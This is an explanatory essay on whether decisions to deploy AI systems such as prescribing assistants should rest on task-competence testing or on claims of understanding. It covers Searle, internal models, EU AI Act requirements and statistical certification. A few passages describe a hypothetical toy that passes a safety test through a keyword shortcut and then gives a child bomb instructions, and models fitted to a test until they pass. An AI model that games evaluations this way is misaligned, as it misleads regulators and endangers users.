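# Competence tests and claims of understanding as grounds for deploying AI systems

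## The question and its terms

Regulators, hospitals and companies now have to decide which jobs an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do. Often the system does a job well in tests, but experts disagree about whether it understands the job. For example, a system that renews prescriptions might make the decision a good doctor would make in nearly every test case. Some researchers tell the health regulator that the system understands what drugs do to patients, while others say it matches patterns in text and understands nothing. The regulator can't wait for them to agree before it approves the system, rejects it, or approves it with conditions.

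A deployment decision is a decision by a regulator, developer or institution to let an AI system do a given job, with or without conditions. Examples include a government agency permitting a system to prescribe drugs, a developer releasing a model, and a hospital using a permitted system on its wards. The conditions might restrict which drugs the system handles, or require a doctor to check a sample of its decisions. Some developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also commit in advance to adding stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, usually dangerous ones, called capability thresholds.

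An understanding claim is a claim that a system does or does not grasp what its inputs and outputs are about. The question is whether anyone needs to settle such a claim before deciding whether to deploy a system. Institutions often make similar decisions about people without doing so. Licensing boards, for example, admit doctors and lawyers to practice based partly on examinations, without a theory of what understanding is.

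Experts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text by predicting what comes next. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the disputes "starkly polarized" and add that researchers have no agreed way of deciding who is right. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers on language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), asked about intelligence rather than understanding. About 77% of senior researchers denied that current systems were intelligent, while about 56% of students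 said they were.

### Turing's test and Searle's room

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing a question of this kind, "Can machines think?", with a test. He thought the original question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing compared the test to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering that question.

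Machines now pass a version of this test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. When the experimenters told OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. This result is of little use to a health regulator deciding whether a system can prescribe safely, since the judges were only trying to identify the human.

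In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) denied that any such test could establish understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a computer running one does nothing more than he does in the room. A well-known reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

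Searle stipulates that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's. His argument needs this, but it means that whatever the man lacks never shows in his answers. If a prescribing system were exactly like the room, its patients would be as safe as a doctor's. A regulator has no such guarantee about a real system, and has to guess from a finite number of answers how good the rest would be.

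### Three uses of "understanding"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding" itself. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, decline to define it, arguing that a definition would bring only false precision to a concept philosophers still contest. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, more usefully sort the rival accounts, partly because people often discover the limits of AI systems only after failures in places like hospitals and courts. Their scheme is more detailed than a deployment decision requires, since it is enough there to distinguish conscious grasp, an internal model that supports correct inference, and reliable use of the relevant considerations.

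Conscious grasp is the experience of knowing what something means. Searle's own term is intentionality, the property of being about something, but his example is probably persuasive partly because readers imagine what it would be like to sit in that room. Chen and colleagues give the case of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The girl can use the word well but lacks the experience. There is no widely accepted measure of such experience, for machines or for anything else.

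An internal model is a structure inside the system that mirrors how the parts of a task depend on one another. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements, and EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, *d* = ½*gt*², which leaves out air resistance. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%, so a regulator who went by the score alone would pick LOOK-UP. But LOOK-UP can't answer when the time isn't in its table, while EQUATION still gives a good answer.

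Real language models seem to contain some of both. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on the inner workings of these models. They find evidence of internal structures for concepts, for facts, and for the principles that connect facts, but also crude shortcuts and memorised fragments in the same model. If they are right, "does the model understand?" has no single answer, and it is better to ask which mechanism the model uses for a particular task.

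Reliable use of the relevant considerations means that the system consistently takes account of what bears on a decision. For a prescription renewal, that would include the dose, the patient's kidney function and the other drugs the patient takes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a similar idea, functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Understanding in this sense does not depend on the mechanism. It requires more than a good score, because a system can ignore a consideration that seldom matters and still score well.

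Conscious grasp could change how a system behaves only indirectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a system might have to experience love to build a correct internal model of it. If so, the experience would affect the system's behaviour through that model. Such a requirement seems unlikely for prescription renewals.

If a system uses an internal model, that model can change its behaviour directly, by giving right answers in cases that nobody trained or tested the system on. Millière and Buckner count something inside a system as a representation only if the system uses it, so that altering it should change the system's behaviour in a matching way. Beckmann and Queloz describe an example in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers found an internal pattern that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they forced the pattern to ten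 times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge.

Reliable use is already a fact about behaviour. If a system stops using a consideration, its decisions change wherever that consideration matters.

An AI system can perform well for a long time before it becomes clear that it lacks a good internal model. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) reports that models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan gave accurate directions 99% of the time. Their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced detours that were valid but unlikely. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the models' predictions, and van Duijn and colleagues recount that it was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The cause may be training data that covers too little of what is possible. In the same research, a model trained on random games of the board game Othello passed the tests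 of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed them. Championship games include only a small part of the possible play, just as taxi rides include only a small part of the possible routes.

An internal model may still fall short of understanding in its fullest sense. Gupta and Pruthi borrow the example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. Someone could track every domino and predict every fall without seeing that a certain domino stays up *because 641 is prime*. This gap matters for a deployment decision only if it leads to wrong decisions somewhere.

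### Underlying ability, performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long separated what someone can do from what they did on one occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, calling the underlying capacity "competence" and its expression on an occasion "performance". Performance can understate or overstate competence. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't follow the wording of the question. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the ability being tested.

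A system can also succeed on a test without having the ability. The test questions may have appeared in its training data, or, as Millière and Buckner point out, some surface feature may happen to correlate with the right answers. The effect can be large. In one experiment, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the hidden sentence was likely English and in 13% when it was unlikely, even though the cipher was no harder. Later models that reason step by step do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

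In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) want evaluators to set consciousness aside and ask what a system needs in order to do a job. They count something as an ability only if the system succeeds reliably, across varied conditions, and not by coincidence, which a single test can't establish. They accept that testing the task alone may be enough where the surroundings are sufficiently constrained, but they warn against assuming this from the start, even for a specialised system.

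Writers use the word "competence" in several ways. In *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025), for example, "formal competence" is mastery of linguistic rules and "functional competence" is the use of language to do things in the world. From here on, competence means demonstrated ability to do a stated task to a stated standard, and a competence test is a test for that, whatever goes on inside the system. This report calls Chomsky's sense of the word "underlying ability", meaning what a system can do across varied conditions. Patients depend on this underlying ability, but a competence test measures only what the system has demonstrated.

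### Two assistants with the same score

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Assistants A and B each decide 500 prescription renewals, and each gets 490 right, or 98%. A's ten errors are spread across all kinds of cases. B ignores drug interactions, the harm two medicines can do together, and its ten errors are the only ten cases that involve one.

Now suppose a clinic with older patients, who take more medicines, adopts both assistants. Interactions occur there in 10% of cases instead of 2%. Let *p* be the share of cases with an interaction. If an assistant is right in a fraction *a* of those cases and a fraction *b* of the others, its overall accuracy is

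accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

For A, both fractions are 0.98 (assuming "scattered" means that its errors are no more common on interactions), so its accuracy is 98% whatever *p* is. For B, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so its accuracy is 1 − *p*.

| Share of cases with an interaction | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 99% |
| 2% (the test) | 98% | 98% |
| 10% (the clinic) | 98% | 90% |

In 500 cases at the clinic, B makes 50 errors and A makes 10. Where interactions are rarer than in the test, B scores higher than A, but all its errors are still of the dangerous kind.

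Anyone who checked which ten cases B missed would see the problem at once, but a smaller test might miss it. A random sample of 50 cases from the original population has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no interactions, and B would then score 100%. Even ten interaction cases are weak evidence, because an assistant that misses a quarter of all interactions would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen.

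B ignores interactions, and this flaw can be described without any claim about understanding. A regulator could add 200 interaction cases to the test, and B would fail. But someone has to think of interactions first, and the next system may ignore something nobody has thought to test.

There are four main positions on what a regulator should do about this. The first is that regulators should test the system thoroughly on its task, in all the conditions they expect, and ignore whether it understands. Opponents of that view hold that nobody can foresee every condition, and that understanding, in the sense of a sound internal model, is what predicts a system's behaviour outside the test. A third position, based on the law on patients who make their own medical decisions, is that regulators should test whether a system uses the relevant considerations as well as whether it gets the answer right.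 That law looks in part at how a person reaches a decision. The fourth position is that some decisions should stay with humans whatever the system scores.

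## The case for testing tasks and ignoring understanding

A regulator who takes this position doesn't have to decide whether AI systems understand things. The claim is only that a deployment decision should depend on how well the system does the job under the conditions in which people will use it. Unlike Turing's proposal, this approach tests the system on the job itself. If the health regulator has tested the prescribing system properly, the approval stands whatever researchers conclude about whether the system understands drugs.

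### Why leave understanding out

A regulator needs criteria it can apply, and there is no agreed test for understanding. If a rule said "the system must understand pharmacology", two officials with different theories of meaning could read the same file and decide differently, and the company wouldn't know what to change before applying again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* finds a similar problem in academic publishing. Two publishers' AI policy states that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking, but an editor can't check a manuscript against a theory of cognition. The paper suggests asking instead which tasks are at issue and how reliably the system does them under documented conditions.

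Asking the system to explain itself wouldn't settle much either. A language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), points out that the account need not match how the model reached its decision.

This argument is a good reason not to make understanding a condition of approval, but it isn't a reason to ignore evidence about a system's inner workings where researchers have a reliable way of getting it. Courts often apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" without defining them precisely. According to Reed and colleagues, they can do so because judges imagine themselves in the person's position and ask what they would have done, and a judge can't do that for a machine.

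A system also helps or harms people through what it does, so a wrong prescription does the same damage whether or not the system that wrote it understood anything. The same reasoning applies to rejecting a system. If doctors made 20 errors in every 1,000 prescription renewals and a system made 10, a regulator who rejected the system for its lack of understanding would be choosing ten extra errors per thousand.

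Some regulation already works this way. Reed and colleagues describe European data protection law and British financial regulation as outcome-based: a firm must achieve certain results, and its reasons for failing don't matter, at least in theory. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence and held the authority responsible for using the system's output.

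However, the Dutch regulator was judging harm that had already happened. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system has test results but no outcomes yet, so the argument from outcomes holds only to the extent that the test predicts them.

A third argument comes from how law treats mental terms. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because of what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. American courts also convict companies, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' mental states to them. American statutes recognise contracts that software makes without human oversight, since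 the decision to use the software supplies the intent. The paper calls the question of whether a system's internal models amount to understanding "beside the point for law".

Gervais and Nay also tried to measure persistence in the face of obstacles, which courts treat as evidence of intent. They asked an AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal with little supervision, to build a small web server with a login. They then sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted files. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. Gervais and Nay's argument doesn't require that the agent wanted anything, and they don't conclude that it did.

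The analogy with intent is weaker than it looks, because Gervais and Nay are asking who should be held responsible for what a system has done. A court can punish a company by attributing intent to it, whether or not anything inside the company corresponds to that intent. But attributing understanding to a prescribing system wouldn't make its next prescription safer. A regulator needs to predict behaviour, so the functional question, which can't be settled by legal practice, is whether knowing about a system's understanding would improve the prediction.

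The last argument comes from medicine, which often uses treatments that work before anyone knows why. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) gives the examples of aspirin and lithium in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium to stabilise mood without being sure how it works. London argues that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than producing and verifying it.

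Good explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these predict death after a heart attack. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

London's argument concerns doctors who don't understand how an AI system works, but it also applies to systems that don't understand medicine, because a trial measures results regardless of what produced them. But a drug trial is informative partly because later patients take the same molecule as the patients in the trial. A developer can replace a model overnight, so a trial of an AI system supports approving only the version tested.

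### Writing a competence standard

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, set out what such a trial would involve. They wrote the paper as a comment on the draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which lawmakers were then still negotiating. They complained that the draft demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no level of quality that anyone could test. (Doms works for TÜV Austria, a company that tests and certifies products, and which would presumably gain from mandatory testing. The statistics are sound either way.)

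They compare a machine-learning system to a knife whose makers have trained it on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife turns out to be unable to cut one variety of apple, and it squashes cucumbers that aren't straight. Nobody could have predicted these failures from the training process, which is too complex to analyse. The only way to learn how often the knife fails is to try it on vegetables picked at random from the kitchens where people will use it. Their standard has three parts.

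The developer defines the domain by describing how someone could draw one random case from the system's future work. The description must be clear enough that engineers who did not help build the system would all understand it the same way. For prescription renewals, it would specify the drugs, the kinds of patient and clinic, the records the system receives, and how often those records are incomplete.

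The definition of the task would also have to cover the people who deal with the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. After some improvements, the system did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. "Running an office vending machine" describes both jobs, so it is too loose a definition to test against.

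To set the minimum performance, someone decides the highest acceptable rate for each way the system could do harm. These rates are targets that the developer has to meet and the tester has to check, whereas in ordinary engineering an analyst estimates how likely each failure is. A regulator might allow a needless referral to a doctor in one out of 20 renewals, but a missed drug interaction in only one out of 100 cases where there is an interaction. Assistant B from the earlier example, which scored 98% overall but missed every interaction, would fail the second requirement.

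The regulator has to set these numbers, since statistics can't supply them. Nessler and colleagues call this "a most delicate task" because it involves ethical choices as well as safety. It means deciding how many missed interactions are acceptable, and which errors to accept in exchange for fewer of another kind. For example, a system that refers more patients to a doctor will miss fewer interactions, but the patients will wait longer.

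In a random test, testers draw new cases from the domain after training has finished and count the failures. No information about those cases may reach the model or its engineers beforehand. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. They argue that once a certificate is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about a fixed test has leaked into training.

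The number of cases follows from simple probability. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the regulator wants at most a 5% chance of passing a system that fails at the rate *p* or worse. If the system has to make no errors at all in the test, *n* must be large enough that

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
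|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

This is a demanding test. Assistant A, which gets 2% of cases wrong, would have about one chance in 400 of making no errors in 299 cases. Even a system that gets only one case in 200 wrong would usually make at least one error and fail. A regulator can allow a few errors by enlarging the sample.

Rare dangers require large random samples. If interactions occur in 2% of renewals, a plain random sample would need about 15,000 renewals to include 299 with interactions. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw extra cases from critical regions if they adjust the calculation to account for the oversampling, so the regulator could sample 299 interaction cases directly.

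The best argument for the whole position is that the calculation assumes nothing about how the system works. The result is the same for a system that has a correct internal model, one that has memorised a table, and one that mixes the two. Random sampling also partly addresses the worry that testers won't think of every danger, because real renewals include problems that nobody listed, and these appear in the sample about as often as they do in the clinic. However, a problem that occurs once in 50,000 renewals will probably not appear in the test, which matters if the problem is fatal.

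The guarantee also has limits, most of which Nessler and colleagues acknowledge. It applies only while a system stays as it was when tested, so each update needs a new test, and frequent automatic updates come too quickly for tests of the same rigour. They think no test beforehand can establish how a system that adapts itself in use will behave. With chatbots, testers can sample typical opening questions, but not the behaviour of users who keep rephrasing a request until they get the answer they want. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases from outside the domain. Nessler and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the difference between a trustworthy system and a careless one lies "exclusively" in defining the domain and testing on it. But they are nearly right about fixed systems that do a narrow job, and the prescribing system could be one of those. Proposals to license clinical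 AI for a limited range of work, as doctors are licensed, rest on a similar idea.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that other EU safety laws already cover. The rest are intended for certain sensitive uses in areas such as education and the administration of justice.

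The official text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance.

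All of this concerns behaviour, and Article 15 doesn't require developers to show that a system understands anything. To that extent the EU favours task testing. But Article 15 sets no accuracy figure and no method for measuring accuracy, and leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. Assistants A and B could both declare an accuracy of 98%, and a clinic reading the instructions couldn't tell them apart unless the developer chose to report interactions separately. Article 9, on risk management, adds a duty to test systems before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. This is closer to what Nessler and colleagues wanted, though someone still has to choose the thresholds.

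The EU expected technical standards to supply much of the detail. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, the system is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act only in October 2026, and it covers how companies manage quality, not how accurate a system should be.

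Lawmakers have responded by postponing the high-risk duties. The original Act would have applied in full by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover.

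The delay counts against the claim that task testing gives regulators criteria they can readily apply. Such criteria may be easier to write than a test of understanding, but the standards bodies have had since May 2023 to write them, and most of the work is unfinished. The work is probably difficult partly because the Act covers so many different jobs. Nessler and colleagues' method needs a separate domain and set of minimums for each one.

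### As good as a human

Reed and colleagues offer a way to set a minimum level of performance without writing a new standard for every job. Where people can measure performance objectively, as in the analysis of medical scans, they think regulators could use those measurements. Most human work has no agreed metrics, and people judge it by peer review, as doctors and academics do. For this work, they propose that an AI system should do at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

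The proposal has practical advantages. Experts in the field can judge the system's work as they judge each other's, and a court can call them as witnesses. The public already accepts the level of risk that comes with human work. A firm already takes the chance that an employee will go rogue, and Reed and colleagues think it will have to take the same chance with an AI system. They offer the standard as a stopgap until better metrics exist, and they expect regulators to raise it as systems improve.

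The proposal refers only to "a human", so it isn't clear which human sets the standard. One footnote suggests that society might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist if specialists are scarce and the system is much faster. Another cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as an explicit version of the standard, but that law requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

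The choice of benchmark can decide whether a system passes. Suppose nine of ten doctors make 10 errors per 1,000 prescription renewals and the tenth makes 110, for an average of 20. A system that makes 15 errors per 1,000 is better than the average doctor but worse than nine of the ten. Patients would benefit greatly if it replaced the tenth doctor, but would be worse off if it replaced any of the others. In a town with no doctor, the system should be compared with patients running out of medicine. A regulator should therefore compare the system with whatever it would actually replace, which may differ between clinics. For a single national approval, a careful and competent professional is the safer benchmark, though it would keep out some systems that would have helped the worst-served patients.

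Testing doctors and an AI system in the same situation is also hard. A doctor can normally phone the patient or notice that he looks unwell. If the test gives doctors only the written record that the system sees, they lose some of their usual advantages, so a system that matches them on the test may still do worse than they do in the clinic.

An AI system can also have the same error rate as doctors but pose a greater risk, because copies of one system tend to make the same mistake everywhere, while different doctors make different mistakes. Reed and colleagues warn of a version of this problem in finance, where firms whose agents rely on similar models may all make the same move at once. But they treat it as a separate matter for regulators and don't include it in the human standard.

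Tasks with no agreed right answer are even harder to test. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy, as Article 15 uses the term, presupposes a standard for calling an output correct. Their example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Reasonable officials would disagree about who should come first, so testers have no agreed answers to check the agent's decisions against.

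A standard of human parity seems to avoid this problem. A panel of experienced housing officers could read a mix of decisions by officials and by the system, without knowing which were which, and mark the ones they considered indefensible. The system would pass if its decisions drew no more objections than the officials' did. Such a test is feasible and would catch plain errors, such as misreading an applicant's income or overlooking a disability.

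A test in which a panel judges single decisions could still miss a bias that appears only across many decisions. Suppose that, in close cases, the system always prefers families with children to older people living alone. Each decision is defensible, and some officials would have made it too. But other officials lean the other way, so older applicants win some of the close cases under human officials and none under the system. A defender of task testing can reply that the panel should also look at the overall pattern, which would expose the preference. The housing authority would then have to say what pattern it wanted, since testing can't determine that. Testers could then check the system against that policy as they would check any other task.

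## The case that understanding predicts behaviour outside the test

A random test supports conclusions about the population that supplied its cases, but a prescribing system in use also has to handle cases from outside that population. Suppose a new drug reaches the market a year after the regulator approved the system. No renewal in the test involved the drug, so the result can't show what the system will do when a patient takes it alongside an older medicine. Two systems with the same score could then behave differently. One that works out interactions from how the body breaks drugs down will probably cope once it has the facts about the new drug, while one that has memorised a list of dangerous pairs will miss any dangerous interaction.

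Let *q* be the share of future cases that fall outside the tested population, *a* the system's accuracy inside that population and *u* its accuracy outside. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qu*.

A good test estimates *a* closely but does not estimate *u*. If *a* is 99.5% and *q* is 5%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 94.5% to 99.5%. To narrow that range, the regulator needs a reason to think that whatever produced the right answers in the test will also produce them elsewhere. On this view, the reason has to come from knowing how the system works, and the best reason would be that it has a sound internal model of the task. "Understanding" here need only mean having such a model, and need not involve conscious experience.

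### Crash tests and benchmarks

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument by comparing AI with cars. American regulators crash cars mainly at 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), but Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, lets them draw conclusions about other speeds too. A slower car decelerates less in a collision, so the force on it is smaller, and a car that withstands the larger force should withstand the smaller one. Drug trials also rely on theory. Pharmacology gives reasons to think that body weight affects how a drug acts, so results from patients of a certain weight apply to later patients of similar weight.

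Deep learning, the method behind language models, has no comparable theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a network until its outputs fit the training data, and the network will use any correlation that improves the fit. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who uses six requests to test whether a talking toy refuses dangerous ones. Only the dangerous requests contain the word "help". A toy that refuses any request containing that word passes the test, then tells a child how to build a bomb because the child asks without using it. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark of any size can show how a deep learning model will behave in future, and that a human should therefore oversee every high-risk use.

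This conclusion goes too far. Six invented requests are a bad sample. A large random sample of children's real conversations with the toy, of the kind Nessler and colleagues recommend, would include dangerous requests that don't contain the word "help". Testing on that sample requires no causal theory as long as future cases come from the same population. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers who keep modifying a model until it passes will end up fitting it to the test, even a hidden one. That is a good objection to reusing a test, but using fresh cases for each attempt would largely meet it. The number of attempts would still matter. If 5% of inadequate systems pass a test by luck, a developer who submits ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

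Cars and drugs also fit the contrast less neatly than the paper suggests. Doctors relied on trials of aspirin and lithium without knowing how either drug worked. And Newton's law doesn't by itself make a car safe at lower speeds. Airbags in some American cars of the 1990s killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions. But engineers could find out why and change the design and the tests, and Stanovsky and colleagues think deep learning lacks this kind of correction. Their argument does support the narrower claim that a regulator needs some theory of the system when future cases differ from the test cases, and that there usually isn't one for AI systems.

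### Two models with the same answers

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a version of this claim. Take a model *f* that gives each case *x* a score *s*(*x*) and decides according to the score. A second model, *f*′, is identical except that it also uses an input *v*, with weight *W*:

*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* · *v*(*x*).

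In every case that could come from the test population, *v* is 0, so the two models give the same answers with the same confidence. No statistic based on those answers can distinguish them, but anyone who could inspect *f*′ would see *W*. After deployment, *v* is 1 in some cases, where the extra term changes the decisions and *f*′ makes mistakes. In a prescribing system, *v* might indicate that a patient's record came from a brand of software that no clinic used at the time of the test.

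Shakhovska and colleagues therefore want regulators to certify a model's explanations as well as its predictions. They define an explanation as a map of how strongly each input affects the output. This map is measured from the model, so it avoids the problem that a chatbot's own account of its reasoning may be false. They think that if a developer lets outsiders see only the model's answers, certification would require access to the model's internals, such as through an audit at the developer's premises.

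The theorem shows only that such a pair of models can exist, and Shakhovska and colleagues say that they aren't claiming deployed models typically contain an input like *v*. The map also shows only that the two models differ, not which of them is right. An input that stayed inactive during the test need not be a fault. *W* could just as well be a correct rule about a disease that none of the test patients had, and then *f* would be the dangerous model. The proposed certificate scores a model by how far its map is from a reference map, so someone must already have a reference they trust. Pharmacologists could probably supply one for prescription renewals, since they know which facts about a patient should change a dose and in which direction, but housing officers who disagree about whom to house first could not.

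### Right answers for relevant reasons

Researchers have examined this problem most closely for moral judgement, where people already use chatbots as advisers. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, a system performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. Competence in this sense is close to reliable use of the relevant considerations, and requires more than demonstrated ability at a task.

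Haas and colleagues want to test AI systems for moral competence because they think it predicts behaviour. They write that it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". One use they have in mind is deciding who receives an organ transplant.

Some researchers see several obstacles to testing whether language models understand morality. Models have been trained on the moral test questions that experts have published, along with commentary on the answers, so a good answer may be memorized. Models are also brittle. In one case, researchers got opposite answers to identical questions by asking for a brief open-ended reply instead of offering multiple choices. What matters morally also depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is acceptable when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Finally, moral norms vary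 between cultures, so there may be no single set of right answers.

The roadmap proposes new questions that a model can't have seen and can't easily guess. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Testers would put each question in several wordings and formats, and would add or remove details. A competent system should respond only to the morally relevant changes. To address cultural differences, Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write separate evaluations. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't think current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

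Most existing tests are much narrower than this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. All but one scored the model's verdicts, and fewer than half asked for reasons. Only three tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all used scenarios that had already been reduced to the morally relevant facts. By the survey's count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

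In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this preparation helps. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people responded to 12 moral scenarios from published research. Respondents listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

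The second experiment used 12 new scenarios, adapted from an unpublished collection. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded language and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also added responses from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features.

Kilov and colleagues report each result as a coefficient *β*, which is 0 when a model and the human respondents are equally good. The chance that a judge prefers the model's response is then 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*)). These are the results for identifying morally relevant features, with that chance in brackets:

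| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models' weakness seems to have been in identifying what mattered.

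The result fits the argument about generalisation, since success on the familiar scenarios didn't carry over to the new ones. But the experiment can't establish why, because the new scenarios were both unpublished and messier. The models may have lost the benefit of memorised examples, tidy presentation, or both. The effects are also modest. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people, which raises some doubt about whether the judges were detecting moral skill. And all six models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems regulators now have to assess.

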